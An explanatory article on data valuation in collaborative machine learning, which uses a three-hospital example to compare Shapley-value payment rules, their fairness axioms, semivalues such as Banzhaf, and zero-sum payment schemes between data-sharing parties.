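# Fair payments for data in collaborative machine learning

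## Pooling data and putting a value on each party's share

Collaborative machine learning means training one model on data that several people or organisations hold separately. The model learns from examples to make predictions about new cases, and it usually predicts better with more, and more varied, examples. Many organisations have too few of their own. A hospital, for instance, sees mostly patients from its own region. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a farmer with limited land and few sensors, and a property agency with a short record of past sales. By combining their data, such parties can obtain a model that none of them could build alone. Data valuation is the attempt to measure how much each party's data added to that model, and a payment rule turns the measurement into money or some other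 reward.

Most of the examples come from medicine. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, calls medical records a classic case of data that are plentiful in total but scattered across many health systems, where cost, privacy and regulation make it hard to build one central database. Federated learning lets the sites train a shared model without moving their records.

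Four American cancer centres, Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, now work this way through the Cancer AI Alliance, which they formed. Its platform covers clinical data from over a million patients, according to The ASCO Post's *AI as Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*. In one of its eight pilot projects, described by Fred Hutch (2026), researchers want to predict which patients with cancer in their bones should have early radiation. They first develop a model on Fred Hutch's records and send it, without the records, to the other centres. Each centre trains the model on about 70% of its de-identified data and returns the results. A central site merges them, and the updated model goes back to every centre for another round. The remaining 30% of the records are used to test it.

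Every centre in that arrangement ends up with the same model. This may suit large research centres, but it becomes contentious when contributions differ widely. Suppose a hospital with 100,000 patient records trains a model with a clinic that has 2,000. The clinic's predictions improve greatly and the hospital's perhaps a little, yet both receive the same model. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, write that the larger contributor will feel "under-rewarded" unless something else makes up the difference. Sim and colleagues point to the cost of collecting data and the risk that sharing it will lose a party its edge over competitors.

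The hospital's complaint is about what it gets compared with the clinic. Its model is no worse than the one it could have trained alone, and giving the clinic a copy doesn't harm the hospital unless the two compete for the same patients. But a hospital that expects no credit for its records may decide not to share them, and the clinic would then lose the most.

### Parties, coalitions and the value function

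Researchers describe who contributed what using terms from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups divide what they produce together. A *party* is a person or organisation that contributes a dataset to the joint training. N is the full group of parties, and n is the number of parties in it. A *coalition* is any subset of the parties, including a single party or the whole group, imagined as training a model on only its members' data.

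The *value function*, written v, assigns each coalition a number for the worth of the model its data would produce. Some authors call it the utility or the characteristic function. To find v for a coalition, one trains a model on its members' data with an agreed algorithm and scores the result, for example by the share of correct predictions on held-back test cases. A coalition with no members has a value of zero. When money is involved, the score must also be converted into a sum of money. Nguyen and colleagues multiply it by a fixed exchange rate. In the data market designed in *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018), the buyer sets the rate. A logistics company, for example, might offer $1,000 for each percentage point by which its demand forecasts improve.

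A dataset has value only for a particular purpose. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, give the example of a model trained on the medical histories of 1,000 patients to predict heart disease. A given patient's record could become more or less valuable if the model instead had to predict the age at which the disease begins, if the learning algorithm changed, or if the other 999 records changed.

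The *marginal contribution* of a party to a coalition is the rise in v when the party joins it. For party i and coalition S, it is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A party's marginal contribution can differ greatly depending on which coalition it joins. Sim and colleagues observe that a party with very little data may be highly valuable to the others if its data are distinctive, and that a party with a rich dataset adds little to a coalition that already holds similar data.

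Extra data can lower v, although theorists often assume that they never do, and Nguyen and colleagues build this assumption into their model. Ghorbani and Zou valued the contributions of 22 British health centres to models that predicted cancer diagnoses from UK Biobank, a large medical research database. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that adding its patients made predictions worse on average. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than those who did not. Ghorbani and Zou suggested this as a possible cause but did not test it further. Whatever the cause, a payment rule for real hospitals has to allow for contributors whose data make predictions worse.

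### An example with three hospitals

An invented example with three hospitals lets us compare rules numerically. Hospitals A and B hold the same information, though possibly about different patients. Once a model has learned from either hospital's records, the other's do not improve it. Hospital C holds different information that is just as useful. The values could stand for thousands of dollars.

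| Coalition | Information in its data | Value v |
|---|---|---|
| No hospital | none | 0 |
| A alone | shared | 6 |
| B alone | shared | 6 |
| C alone | C's own | 6 |
| A and B | shared | 6 |
| A and C | shared and C's own | 12 |
| B and C | shared and C's own | 12 |
| A, B and C | shared and C's own | 12 |

C's marginal contribution is 6 whichever coalition it joins. A's is 6, or 0 if B is already in the coalition. B's is likewise 6, or 0 if A is already there.

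The example assumes complete overlap to isolate its effect from everything else. In practice, two hospitals with similar patients would still improve each other's model somewhat, because a larger sample averages out more chance variation. Most real cases lie between A's relation to B and A's relation to C.

### Three sources of reward

The reward for a group's members can come from an outside buyer who brings money but no data. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a system they were building with a large American hospital, in which patients submit parts of their medical records to a data market and analysts pay to train models on them. The analysts' payment then has to be divided among the patients in the right proportions. In the similar market that Agarwal and colleagues propose, shops sell records of customer traffic,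 logistics companies pay according to how much their forecasts improve, and the market shares the proceeds among the shops. In the three-hospital example, a buyer who pays the full value of the best model brings in 12.

Often there is no such buyer. The parties may want the model for their own use, or privacy rules or fear of competitors may keep them from selling it. They can then pay each other. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market in which every party both buys and sells. Each party submits its training data, along with test cases that define the task it cares about. It also pays a deposit, which is larger the further its own model falls short of perfect performance. The market trains a better model for the party and refunds the part of the deposit that covers improvement it did not deliver.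 Each party is also paid for what its data contributed to the others' models. A party's net result is its earnings as a seller minus the price of its own improvement, and these results sum to zero across all parties. In the example, each hospital's model rises from 6 to 12. If each hospital pays the full worth of its improvement, the common pool holds 18 before any payments are made from it.

Other schemes involve no payments and instead give each party a model whose quality depends on its contribution. Sim and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2020 and left out money for several reasons. Hospitals and similar parties mostly want good predictions. A government that encourages the collaboration may not be able to pay firms out of taxes. If parties must pay to take part, the amount is open to dispute, and some with valuable data will not have the money. Their scheme lowers a model's quality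 by adding random noise to the pooled data before training. In the example, such a scheme could give a hospital a model worth between 6, the value of the model it could build alone, and 12.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that both ways of managing without an outside buyer exclude someone. A fee excludes a hospital that has useful records but no budget. Model rewards give a party with poor data a poor model, even if it would gladly pay for a good one. They therefore combine the two, so that a party that cannot afford its full payment accepts a somewhat weaker model. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) keeps to model rewards but measures contributions as ratios instead of differences. *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that sets the reward and the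 payment together.

### Copies cost nothing

If an outside buyer pays 12 for the hospitals' model, a dollar that goes to A cannot also go to C. But the hospitals can copy the model itself at almost no cost, so all three can hold the full version. Each then has a model worth 12, which makes 36 in all, although the table gives the whole group a value of only 12. Sim and colleagues note that, in general, the total value the parties receive can exceed v(N) when they are rewarded with models. Classical game theory mostly deals with a fixed sum that the players must split, so its rules need some adaptation for model rewards.

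Because a model can be copied, giving B a weaker one does not improve anyone else's. The lost quality is waste, accepted for fairness or to encourage parties to contribute more. Competition complicates this, because a model may be worth less to one hospital once its rival has it too. A table with a single number for each coalition leaves out such effects.

Data are as easy to copy as models, so a party could enter the same records under two names and hope to be paid twice. Agarwal et al. and Ohrimenko et al. both took this risk into account when they designed their markets.

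### What are A and B owed?

Either A or B could have supplied the shared information alone. If one of them withdraws, the other and C still reach 12, but if both withdraw, C drops to 6. One can argue that C owes neither of them anything, since C could always have got the information from the other, and competition between them would push the price down to nothing. One can also argue that A and B together gave C something worth 6, and that it would be odd for two suppliers to earn nothing where a single supplier would have earned a good deal. A and B both gain from C, whose information nobody else has, and neither gains anything from the other, yet some payment rules have them credit each other anyway. *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, a survey by Sim, Xu and Low, lists among the common requirements that parties with equal contributions receive equal values. This requirement treats A and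 B equally but doesn't determine how much each should get.

### How valuation entered machine learning

People put prices on data long before they asked how much each party's training data was worth. Jia (2020), in *What is my data worth?*, groups the older methods into prices per query, prices based on features such as a dataset's age and credibility, and auctions. In Jia's view, none of them properly accounted for how much the data helped with a particular task. Game theory offered another method, the Shapley value, a 1953 rule that credits each player with the average of its marginal contributions. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) recounts how researchers had already applied it to private information and data markets, but Jia and colleagues note that this earlier work relied on simple models of what data are worth, for which the Shapley value could be written as a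 formula.

In 2019 Jia and colleagues and Ghorbani and Zou, in separate papers, applied the rule to machine learning. They treated each source of training data as a player and the performance of the trained model as what the players jointly achieve. The main obstacle was computation, because the exact calculation requires the value of every coalition. For the 22 British health centres, that means training more than four million models. Ghorbani and Zou therefore added the sources in random orders, averaged the gains from each source, and stopped each run once further data made little difference. Jia and colleagues reduced the number of model evaluations from the order of N² log N to N(log N)², where N is the number of data sources.

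Payment was the stated motive in both papers, but other uses followed quickly. Ghorbani and Zou showed that mislabeled examples tend to receive low values, so someone checking a dataset can find errors sooner by starting with the lowest-valued examples. They also used the values of existing patients to choose which of 2,000 candidates to add to a medical dataset, and the model improved faster than when they added patients at random. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the applications into pricing, selecting data, weighting the contributions of several sources, and explaining a model's output. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the method as increasingly standard for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

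Cleaning a dataset requires only a ranking of the data by value, as Sim, Xu and Low observe, so a method that doubled every value would work equally well. But hospitals that will pay each other based on these values need the amounts to be right.

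## The Shapley value and the fairness rules behind it

Hospital A adds 6 to the group if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after B, so a single marginal contribution can't settle what A should get. The Shapley value gets round this by averaging. Imagine that the parties join one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the rise in v at the moment it joins. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. For n parties,

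φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

The sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of parties ahead of party i in each order. Three hospitals can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 6 |

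A arrives before B in half of the orders, so A and B each average 3. C adds 6 in every position. Each row adds up to 12, the value of the full group, so the averages do too.

Several orders can put the same parties ahead of A, and grouping them gives a second version of the formula:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every coalition S without party i, and s is the number of parties in S. For A, the weight is 1/3 when nobody is ahead of it, 1/6 when only B is, 1/6 when only C is, and 1/3 when both are. Its marginal contributions in those four cases are 6, 0, 6 and 0, which again gives 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3. The weights treat every coalition size as equally likely, and every coalition of the same size as equally likely. The hospitals can hand over their records on the same day, because the arrival orders are only a way of computing the average.

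### Four axioms

In *A value for n-person games*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1953) listed a few properties that a value ought to have and proved that averaging over orders is the only rule that has them all. Authors now usually list four properties, or axioms. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, define them as follows, where φᵢ(v) is what party i gets when the value function is v.

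- Efficiency: the amounts add up to the value of the full group, so Σφᵢ(v) = v(N). If a buyer pays 12 for the hospitals' model, the hospitals receive 12 between them, with nothing left over and no shortfall.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). A and B meet this condition, so they must receive equal payments.
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0. A hospital that submits an empty file gets nothing. B is not a null player, because its records are worth 6 to any coalition that lacks A.
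- Additivity: for any two value functions v and w, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). Suppose the hospitals' pooled records go into one model that predicts strokes and another that predicts kidney failure, and each model has its own buyer. A hospital should then get the same total whether the group settles the two sales separately or together. Linearity, a slightly stronger version, adds that multiplying v by a constant multiplies every payment by it, so a switch from dollars to euros changes nobody's share.

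The entry on the *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's own list of only three axioms. Its efficiency axiom also covers null players. If a group contains every party that makes any difference, the payments inside that group must add up to its value, so anyone outside it receives nothing.

Luo, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility*, restate the four axioms for data owners who share a buyer's payment. They also use additivity to calculate the owners' shares when a buyer pays by the record, as some data marketplaces allow. Dividing the price of each record separately and adding up the shares is much faster than valuing every coalition of owners.

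### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof starts with a simple case, the *unanimity game*, whose value function u_R equals 1 for every coalition that contains all of a particular group R and 0 for every other coalition. For example, a rare-disease model might work only if three particular registries all take part. Suppose the model is worth c. Parties outside R never change the value, so the null player axiom gives them 0. Parties inside R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to c. Any rule that obeys these three axioms must therefore give each member of R the amount c/|R|, where |R| is the size of R.

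Any value function is a sum of unanimity games with suitable multipliers, some of which may be negative. The multiplier of a coalition is its value minus the multipliers of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In the three-hospital example each hospital alone has multiplier 6. The pair A and B has 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, and every other multiplier comes out at 0. So

v = 6u_A + 6u_B + 6u_C − 6u_AB.

The last term corrects for counting the shared information twice. Additivity lets us divide each term separately. A gets 6 from the first term and half of the −6 from the last, for a total of 3. B likewise gets 3, and C gets 6.

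The same steps work for any v, so at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms. The average over orders satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does. In every order the parties' marginal contributions add up to v(N), and a null party contributes nothing. Swapping two interchangeable parties in every order gives the same list of orders, so their averages are equal. The average for a sum of two value functions is the sum of the two averages.

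Shapley proved the theorem for value functions under which two separate groups never lose value by merging. Overlapping data break that condition, since A and B are worth 6 each when apart but only 6 together. Later proofs removed the restriction, so the theorem does apply to data. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that a payment rule for three hospitals doesn't have to satisfy the axioms in every imaginable game. It is enough to apply them to the *subgames* of the case at hand, in which only one coalition's members count, and to the games one can build by adding and subtracting those subgames.

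### From the axioms to a fair payment

The usual case for paying people their Shapley value rests on this theorem. Its premises are:

1. The value function contains everything that matters for dividing the reward.
2. A fair division satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

If the axioms and the value function are right, the Shapley value is the fair division, because the theorem shows that no other division satisfies the axioms.

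Shapley's paper explicitly assumes that the value function v represents the game adequately. That is a large assumption for data, because v does not reflect whether C spent ten times as much as A on collecting its records, which hospital needs the money, or which had the information first. The paper also offered the value for a different purpose, as an estimate of what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player. Other theorists only later considered it as a rule that an arbitrator might impose.

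#### Is additivity a matter of fairness?

Symmetry and the null player axiom are easy to recognise as claims about fairness. Additivity is harder to recognise as one, and game theorists objected to it within a few years of Shapley's paper. Parties to two ventures may have a different bargaining position when both are negotiated together, so it isn't obvious that their total payment should be the sum of what they would receive from each venture separately.

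Suppose one buyer will pay 1 for a model that needs the records of clinics X and Y, and another will pay 1 for a model that needs those of Y and Z. If the two clinics in each sale split the payment equally, X gets ½, Y gets 1 and Z gets ½, which are the Shapley values. Now suppose the clinics negotiate both sales together, with 2 to divide. Y can block both sales by withholding its records, and so can X and Z acting together. If we treat this as a bargain between two sides of equal strength, Y gets 1 and the others get ½ each, which matches the Shapley values. If we treat it as a bargain among three clinics that must all cooperate to earn the 2, they could just as well take ⅔ each.

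The result reverses if the second model needs the records of all three clinics. X and Y can still earn 1 without Z, leaving the extra 1 earned when Z joins to be divided. Under the two-sided argument, Z gets half of it and X and Y share the other half, for totals of ¾, ¾ and ½. Under the three-way argument, each clinic gets a third of it, for totals of ⅚, ⅚ and ⅓. The Shapley value now matches the three-way split, so each argument contradicts it in one of the two cases.

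The example doesn't refute additivity, but it shows that common ideas about fair bargaining don't imply it. The case for the axiom in a data market is more practical. Payments don't depend on how an administrator bundles the sales, so nobody has a reason to lobby for one bundle over another. Additivity also lets the parties audit the payments case by case, since a model's accuracy on 1,000 test cases is an average over those cases. These are good reasons for bookkeeping, but they hardly show that another division would be unjust. The game theorists who raised the objection admitted that they would use the Shapley value themselves if they had to arbitrate, since they had nothing better to offer.

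#### Replacing additivity with monotonicity

The Shapley value can be justified without additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with a single condition, *strong monotonicity*. It requires that a party's payment not fall if v changes so that the party's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

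The hospital example shows how the proof works. If a party's marginal contributions are the same under two value functions, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so the party's payment must be the same too. When every coalition has a value of 0, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. When only C's data matters, with a value of 6, A and B still contribute nothing, so they still get 0, and efficiency gives C the whole 6. In the original example, C also adds 6 to every coalition, so it gets 6 again. The remaining 6 goes to A and B, who are interchangeable and get 3 each. The proof doesn't use additivity, so anyone who thinks that 3, 3 and 6 is unfair must object to equal treatment of A and B, to paying out the full 12, or to basing C's payment on its own contributions alone.

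The main moral commitment in Young's version is that last idea, that a party's payment depends only on its own marginal contributions. Young points out that additivity and the null player axiom together already imply this, so the original axioms contain the same commitment less visibly. It is a substantive view about fairness, and some people reject it. *Characterizing the ELS Values* (2025) describes the broad class of rules that are efficient, linear and symmetric, which includes the Shapley value. It also includes the average of the Shapley value and an equal split, which would pay A and B 3.5 each and C 5. Under this mixed rule, a fourth hospital with an empty file would still receive 1.5. If C's information became worth 60 instead of 6, A's Shapley value would stay at 3 because A's contributions would not change, but the mixed rule would pay A 12.5. Monotonicity rules out A benefiting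 from C's good fortune in this way, but whether A should benefit is a question of distributive justice.

More recently, Basteck and Huettner (2023) derived the Shapley value from concerns about manipulation. They replaced additivity with the requirements that a coalition cannot raise its members' total payoff by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by reducing its own worth. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets both requirements along with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. For efficient rules, the requirement about shifting worth amounts to a weaker form of Young's principle. Someone who rejects additivity therefore still has several other arguments for the Shapley value to answer.

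#### What efficiency means when accuracy isn't money

In the three-hospital example, if a buyer pays 12, efficiency requires the hospitals' shares to add up to 12. Efficiency means less when v is a percentage of correct predictions and there is no buyer. Shapley's paper assumed that value is objective and that players can transfer it among themselves, but one hospital can't transfer percentage points of accuracy to another.

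Wang and Jia (2022, *Data Banzhaf*) call efficiency the most controversial of the four axioms in machine learning. They report an argument from Kwon and Zou, who proposed a rival to the Shapley value, that the axiom isn't essential in this field because performance scores often have no direct link to money and many uses of data values depend only on the ranking. Both observations are right, but when the parties pay each other, the group has to fund whatever the rule awards. If the awards exceed what the group has, the scheme runs a deficit. If they fall short, the group must divide the remainder by some further rule, which becomes part of the payment scheme and needs its own defence. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979, *Value Theory Without Efficiency*) studied rules without the axiom, but they were interested in describing a player's prospects in a game, and they called efficiency a natural requirement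 for fair division.

Efficiency is harder to apply when no money changes hands. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division by Contribution*, consider a funder with $200,000 and five research proposals, each able to use up to $100,000. The proposals' Shapley values add up to the greatest total impact the budget can buy. But impact can't be transferred between projects, and no allocation of the grants gives every proposal its full Shapley value. The best allocation guarantees each one 72.2% of it. Bei and colleagues therefore treat the Shapley value as a benchmark to approach. For model rewards, whose total can exceed v(N), Sim and colleagues replace efficiency with a weaker condition, that at least one party receives a model as good as the full data allow.

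### Strict desirability and strict monotonicity

Symmetry and the null player axiom cover only parties that contribute exactly the same and parties that contribute nothing. They don't guarantee a larger reward for a party that contributes more. Sim and colleagues therefore added two conditions for collaborative learning.

*Strict desirability* requires that party i receive strictly more than party j if adding i to a coalition that has neither of them is always at least as good as adding j, and is better for at least one such coalition.

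*Strict monotonicity* requires party i's reward to strictly increase when at least one coalition containing i becomes more valuable, for instance because i has collected more data, while no other coalition containing i loses value and the coalitions without i keep the same value. The rule applies only if i's old reward was below the new value of the full group. It rules out an unchanged reward as well as a fall, which is all that Young's condition rules out.

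Two simple payment rules fail both tests. One gives each party its *stand-alone value*, the worth of a model trained on its data alone. All three hospitals would then get 6. But strict desirability requires a higher reward for C than for A, because the two are worth the same alone, while adding C to B raises the value from 6 to 12 and adding A to B leaves it at 6. The rule also fails strict monotonicity. If A collects records that are useless alone but raise the value of A and C together, and of the full group, from 12 to 13, A's reward should rise, but its stand-alone value stays at 6.

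The other rule gives each party its leave-one-out value, the fall in v when that party leaves the full group. A and B get 0 each, since either can replace the other, and C gets 6. This doesn't break strict desirability in the original example, because C still receives more than A or B. But suppose B's records were poorly coded, so that they were worth only 3 alone but became as useful as A's once C's records helped to interpret them. A's records would then be worth more than B's alone and the same as B's when combined with C's, so giving both parties 0 would break strict desirability. The Shapley value would give A 3.5 and B 2.

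Leave-one-out fails strict monotonicity in a similar way. Suppose A adds records that repeat part of C's information, so that the value of A alone and the value of A with B each rise from 6 to 7, while the value of the full group stays at 12. A's leave-one-out value remains 0, but its Shapley value rises from 3 to 3.5.

This last case also shows a drawback of the condition. The pool still holds 12, so A's extra 0.5 comes from C, whose Shapley value falls from 6 to 5.5 even though C has done nothing different and the final model is no better than before. Strict monotonicity gives A a reason to collect more data, some of which may be of no use to the group.

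### Semivalues

Stand-alone and leave-one-out values belong to the same family as the Shapley value. Dubey and colleagues called its members *semivalues*. Each one is a weighted average of a party's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition:

ψᵢ(v) = Σ p(s) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Again the sum runs over every coalition S without i, and s is the size of S. The weights p(s) are nonnegative and add up to 1 over all these coalitions. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that is also efficient.

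Dubey and colleagues proved that any semivalue that works for groups of all sizes is a party's average contribution to a random group. Each other party joins the group independently with probability t, where t is itself drawn at random between 0 and 1. Semivalues differ only in the distribution of t. In the three-hospital example, A adds 6 when B is absent and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is 6 times the average of 1 − t. C always adds 6, so its average is 6.

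| Rule | How it chooses t | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone value | always 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Beta Shapley, weighted towards small coalitions | a beta distribution, here with average ¼ | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Shapley value | every t equally likely | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Banzhaf value | always ½ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out value | always 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Kwon and Zou's *Beta Shapley* draws t from a beta distribution, whose two adjustable settings let the user shift the emphasis between small and large coalitions. The *Banzhaf value* gives every coalition of the other parties the same weight. Its payments total 12 here only by coincidence. If C held the same information as A and B, the group would be worth 6, and each hospital would add value only to the empty coalition, one of the four it could join. The Banzhaf value would then give each hospital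 1.5, or 4.5 in all, whereas the Shapley value would give each 2.

Except for the Shapley value, all the rules in the table give up efficiency and keep the other three axioms. The two crudest, stand-alone and leave-one-out values, also fail strict desirability and strict monotonicity, because each uses coalitions of only one size. A semivalue that gives some weight to every size, such as the Banzhaf value, satisfies both conditions, so they don't single out the Shapley value. Sim and colleagues note that their reward scheme could use other rules that meet the same conditions.

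Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value for its tolerance of noise rather than for fairness. Training a neural network involves chance, so v changes a little each time one trains the same model on the same data. They valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated. Their average correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They found that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise in the scores before it might reverse the order of two data points that the true scores clearly separate. This advantage is probably smaller when the parties are institutions, because a whole hospital's records should stand out from the noise far more clearly than the single images in their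 experiment, each of which has a tiny effect on the model.

A group that liked the Banzhaf value could restore efficiency by scaling all the payments to match the money available. The scaled rule would still treat equals equally and give null players nothing, so by the uniqueness theorem it must violate additivity. Suppose the three hospitals make two sales at 6 each. In the first, all three hold the same information, and in the second, only A's records are useful. If the sales are settled separately, the scaled rule pays B 2 for the first and nothing for the second. If they are settled together, B receives about 1.71 and A gains what B and C lose, so A would prefer one contract covering both sales and B would prefer separate contracts.

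## How much one party should pay another

The Shapley values of 3, 3 and 6 add up to 12, so paying each hospital its value would take 12 from an outside buyer. Without a buyer, any money one hospital receives has to come from the others, so the payments must add up to zero.

The Shapley values still show who contributed more. If each hospital paid a fee of 4 into a pool and the three divided the 12 by Shapley value, A and B would each lose 1 and C would gain 2. With a fee of 8, every net payment would double. Shapley's axioms don't determine the fee, because they concern how to divide a given sum. Ohrimenko and colleagues (2019) and Nguyen and colleagues (2022) proposed rules that do determine it, but the rules give different amounts.

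### A market with fees and payouts

In the 2019 market, each party pays for the improvement in its model. This improvement, aᵢ, is the value of party i's final model minus the value of the model it could train alone. For each hospital, aᵢ is 12 − 6 = 6, the part of its deposit that the market doesn't refund.

The three charges make a pool of 18, and the market pays it out in proportion to Shapley values. It computes these values on a new value function, which adds to the worth of a coalition's model the gain that each member makes by using it instead of its own:

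u(S) = v(S) + Σ [v(S) − v({j})],

where the sum runs over the members j of S. Together A and C have a model worth 12, and each gains 6 from it, so u is 24. The same holds for B and C. A and B gain nothing from each other, so for them u is only 6. For all three hospitals it is 12 + 18 = 30, and for a single hospital it is 6.

Averaged over the six orders in which the hospitals can arrive, A and B each add 7 to u and C adds 16, for a total of 30. Each hospital paid 6 into a pool of 18, which is divided in proportion to these amounts. A and B therefore receive 4.2 each, a net loss of 1.8, and C receives 9.6, a net gain of 3.6.

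Ohrimenko and colleagues list three fairness properties for such a market, and their market has all three. Total payouts equal total charges, two parties with the same training data and test cases are treated equally, and a party whose model doesn't improve gets at least its deposit back. They also chose the value function so that, under their assumptions, a party can't profit by entering its data twice.

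### A rule from four axioms

Nguyen and colleagues start from the requirement that the payments add up to zero and ask which rule follows. Let pᵢ be the net amount that party i receives, so that a negative pᵢ is a payment. They keep symmetry and linearity from the Shapley value and change the other two axioms:

- Balance replaces efficiency: Σpᵢ = 0.
- A new dummy party axiom replaces the null player axiom. A party whose data never improve any model pays v(N), the whole value of the model it receives.

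Only one rule satisfies all four:

pᵢ = nφᵢ − v(N).

The proof reduces the problem to Shapley's by adding v(N) to every party's pᵢ. The new amounts are still symmetric and linear, they add up to n × v(N), and a dummy party gets 0. By the uniqueness theorem, they must be the Shapley values of the game n × v, which are nφᵢ.

Hospitals A and B each receive 3 × 3 − 12 = −3, so each pays 3, and C receives 3 × 6 − 12 = 6. Nguyen and colleagues describe these payments using a pool. Each hospital first deposits 12, the amount it would pay if it had brought no data, which makes a pool of 36. The hospitals then share their data and withdraw three times their Shapley values, or 9, 9 and 18. The multiplier is 3 because each hospital's data go into three copies of the model. A party pays if its Shapley value is below the group's average and receives money if it is above.

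### Who pays whom

Net amounts don't determine who pays whom. If A paid B an extra 5, B paid C an extra 5 and C paid A an extra 5, nobody's total would change. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set out separate axioms for the payment pᵢⱼ that party i makes to party j:

- Fair cost: party i's payments add up to v(N) − v(i), the full value of the improvement in its model.
- Conditional symmetry: if two parties add the same amount to every coalition that contains i, then i pays them equally.
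- Conditional dummy party: i pays nothing to a party that adds nothing to any coalition containing i.
- Linearity, as before.

These axioms again leave only one solution, which Nguyen and colleagues call the *conditional Shapley value*. The amount i owes j is j's average marginal contribution over the orders in which i comes first:

φⱼ|ᵢ(v) = (1/(n − 1)!) Σ [v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over the orders that begin with i, and P is the set of parties ahead of j. This is an ordinary Shapley value in a smaller game. The players are the parties other than i, and a coalition of them is worth whatever its data add to i's own.

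C already has its own information, and either A or B can supply the rest. When C arrives first, A adds 6 if it arrives before B and nothing otherwise. The same is true of B, so C owes them 3 each. When A arrives first, B always adds 0 and C always adds 6, so A owes C 6 and owes B nothing.

| Payer | To A | To B | To C | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | – | 6 | 6 |
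| C | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Total received | 3 | 3 | 12 | |
| Net amount | −3 | −3 | +6 | |

The net amounts match those from the first set of axioms, and they do so for any value function. To see why, sort the arrival orders by who comes first. Each party leads in 1/n of them. When i leads, it adds v(i), and when some other party j leads, i adds φᵢ|ⱼ on average. Multiplying by n gives

nφᵢ = v(i) + Σ φᵢ|ⱼ,

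with the sum over all the other parties j. For A this is 9 = 6 + 0 + 3. Party i receives the sum on the right and pays v(N) − v(i), and the difference between the two is nφᵢ − v(N).

A gets a model worth 12 and pays 3 on net, so it ends up with 9. The decomposition shows that this is the 6 it could have had alone plus the 3 that C pays it. Under this rule, each party pays exactly what the others' information is worth to it, so it gains only by selling its own. As long as extra data never lower v, no party ends up worse off than it would be alone, but a party whose data help nobody else gains nothing.

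Splitting one buyer's payment equally among interchangeable suppliers is standard in this literature. *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* considers many suppliers with identical data, whose Shapley credit shrinks as their number grows. If ten hospitals held A's information, C would pay each 0.6. In *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets*, a party that imports another's model instead pays the model's marginal benefit, given the others it has imported, minus a term that depends on how different the two models are. Leaving that term aside, A and B would each pay C 6. C would pay neither, because it could lose either one without harm. The net amounts for A, B and C would be −6, −6 and +12, and A and B would be no better off than if they had trained alone.

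### Two parties: overlap drops out

With two parties, the rule of Nguyen and colleagues becomes very simple. Party 1's Shapley value is half of v(1) + v(N) − v(2), so

p₁ = v(1) + v(N) − v(2) − v(N) = v(1) − v(2).

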